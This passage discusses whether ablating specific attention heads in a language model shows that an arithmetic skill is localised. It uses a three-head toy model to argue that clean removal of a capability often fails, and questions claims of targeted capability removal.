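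The opposing view is that the heads are necessary parts of a larger process but can't perform the task alone. Bair and colleagues accept this much, and describe their heads as necessary but not sufficient. In a later paper from the same group, Nguyen and colleagues add that ablating a head measures the effect of removing it but doesn't reveal what it computes.

Their simplified attention model also shows why finding a skill in one place doesn't guarantee that it can be removed cleanly. The model has three heads and has to learn three features. Training concentrates each feature in a single head, but which head is random. The feature that helps one task and hinders the other has a head to itself only if both of the other features end up elsewhere:

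(2/3) × (2/3) = 4/9

In the remaining five ninths of cases, removing that head also removes a feature that one of the tasks needs. Most attempts at clean removal therefore fail, even though every feature is perfectly localised. A real model has far more heads, which should make sharing rarer, but it also has far more features to fit into them.

The two views differ less about the existing results than about what would happen if the ablated model were retrained. If the five heads were a self-contained module for arithmetic, the model would have to learn to calculate from scratch, but if they only deliver operands, a little training of other heads should restore most of the skill. Bair and colleagues didn't retrain their ablated models. They write that unlearning aims to remove knowledge reliably, whereas they damage the model to locate a capability. But they also say that ablating these heads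 enables targeted removal of capabilities, which goes beyond what their experiments show.
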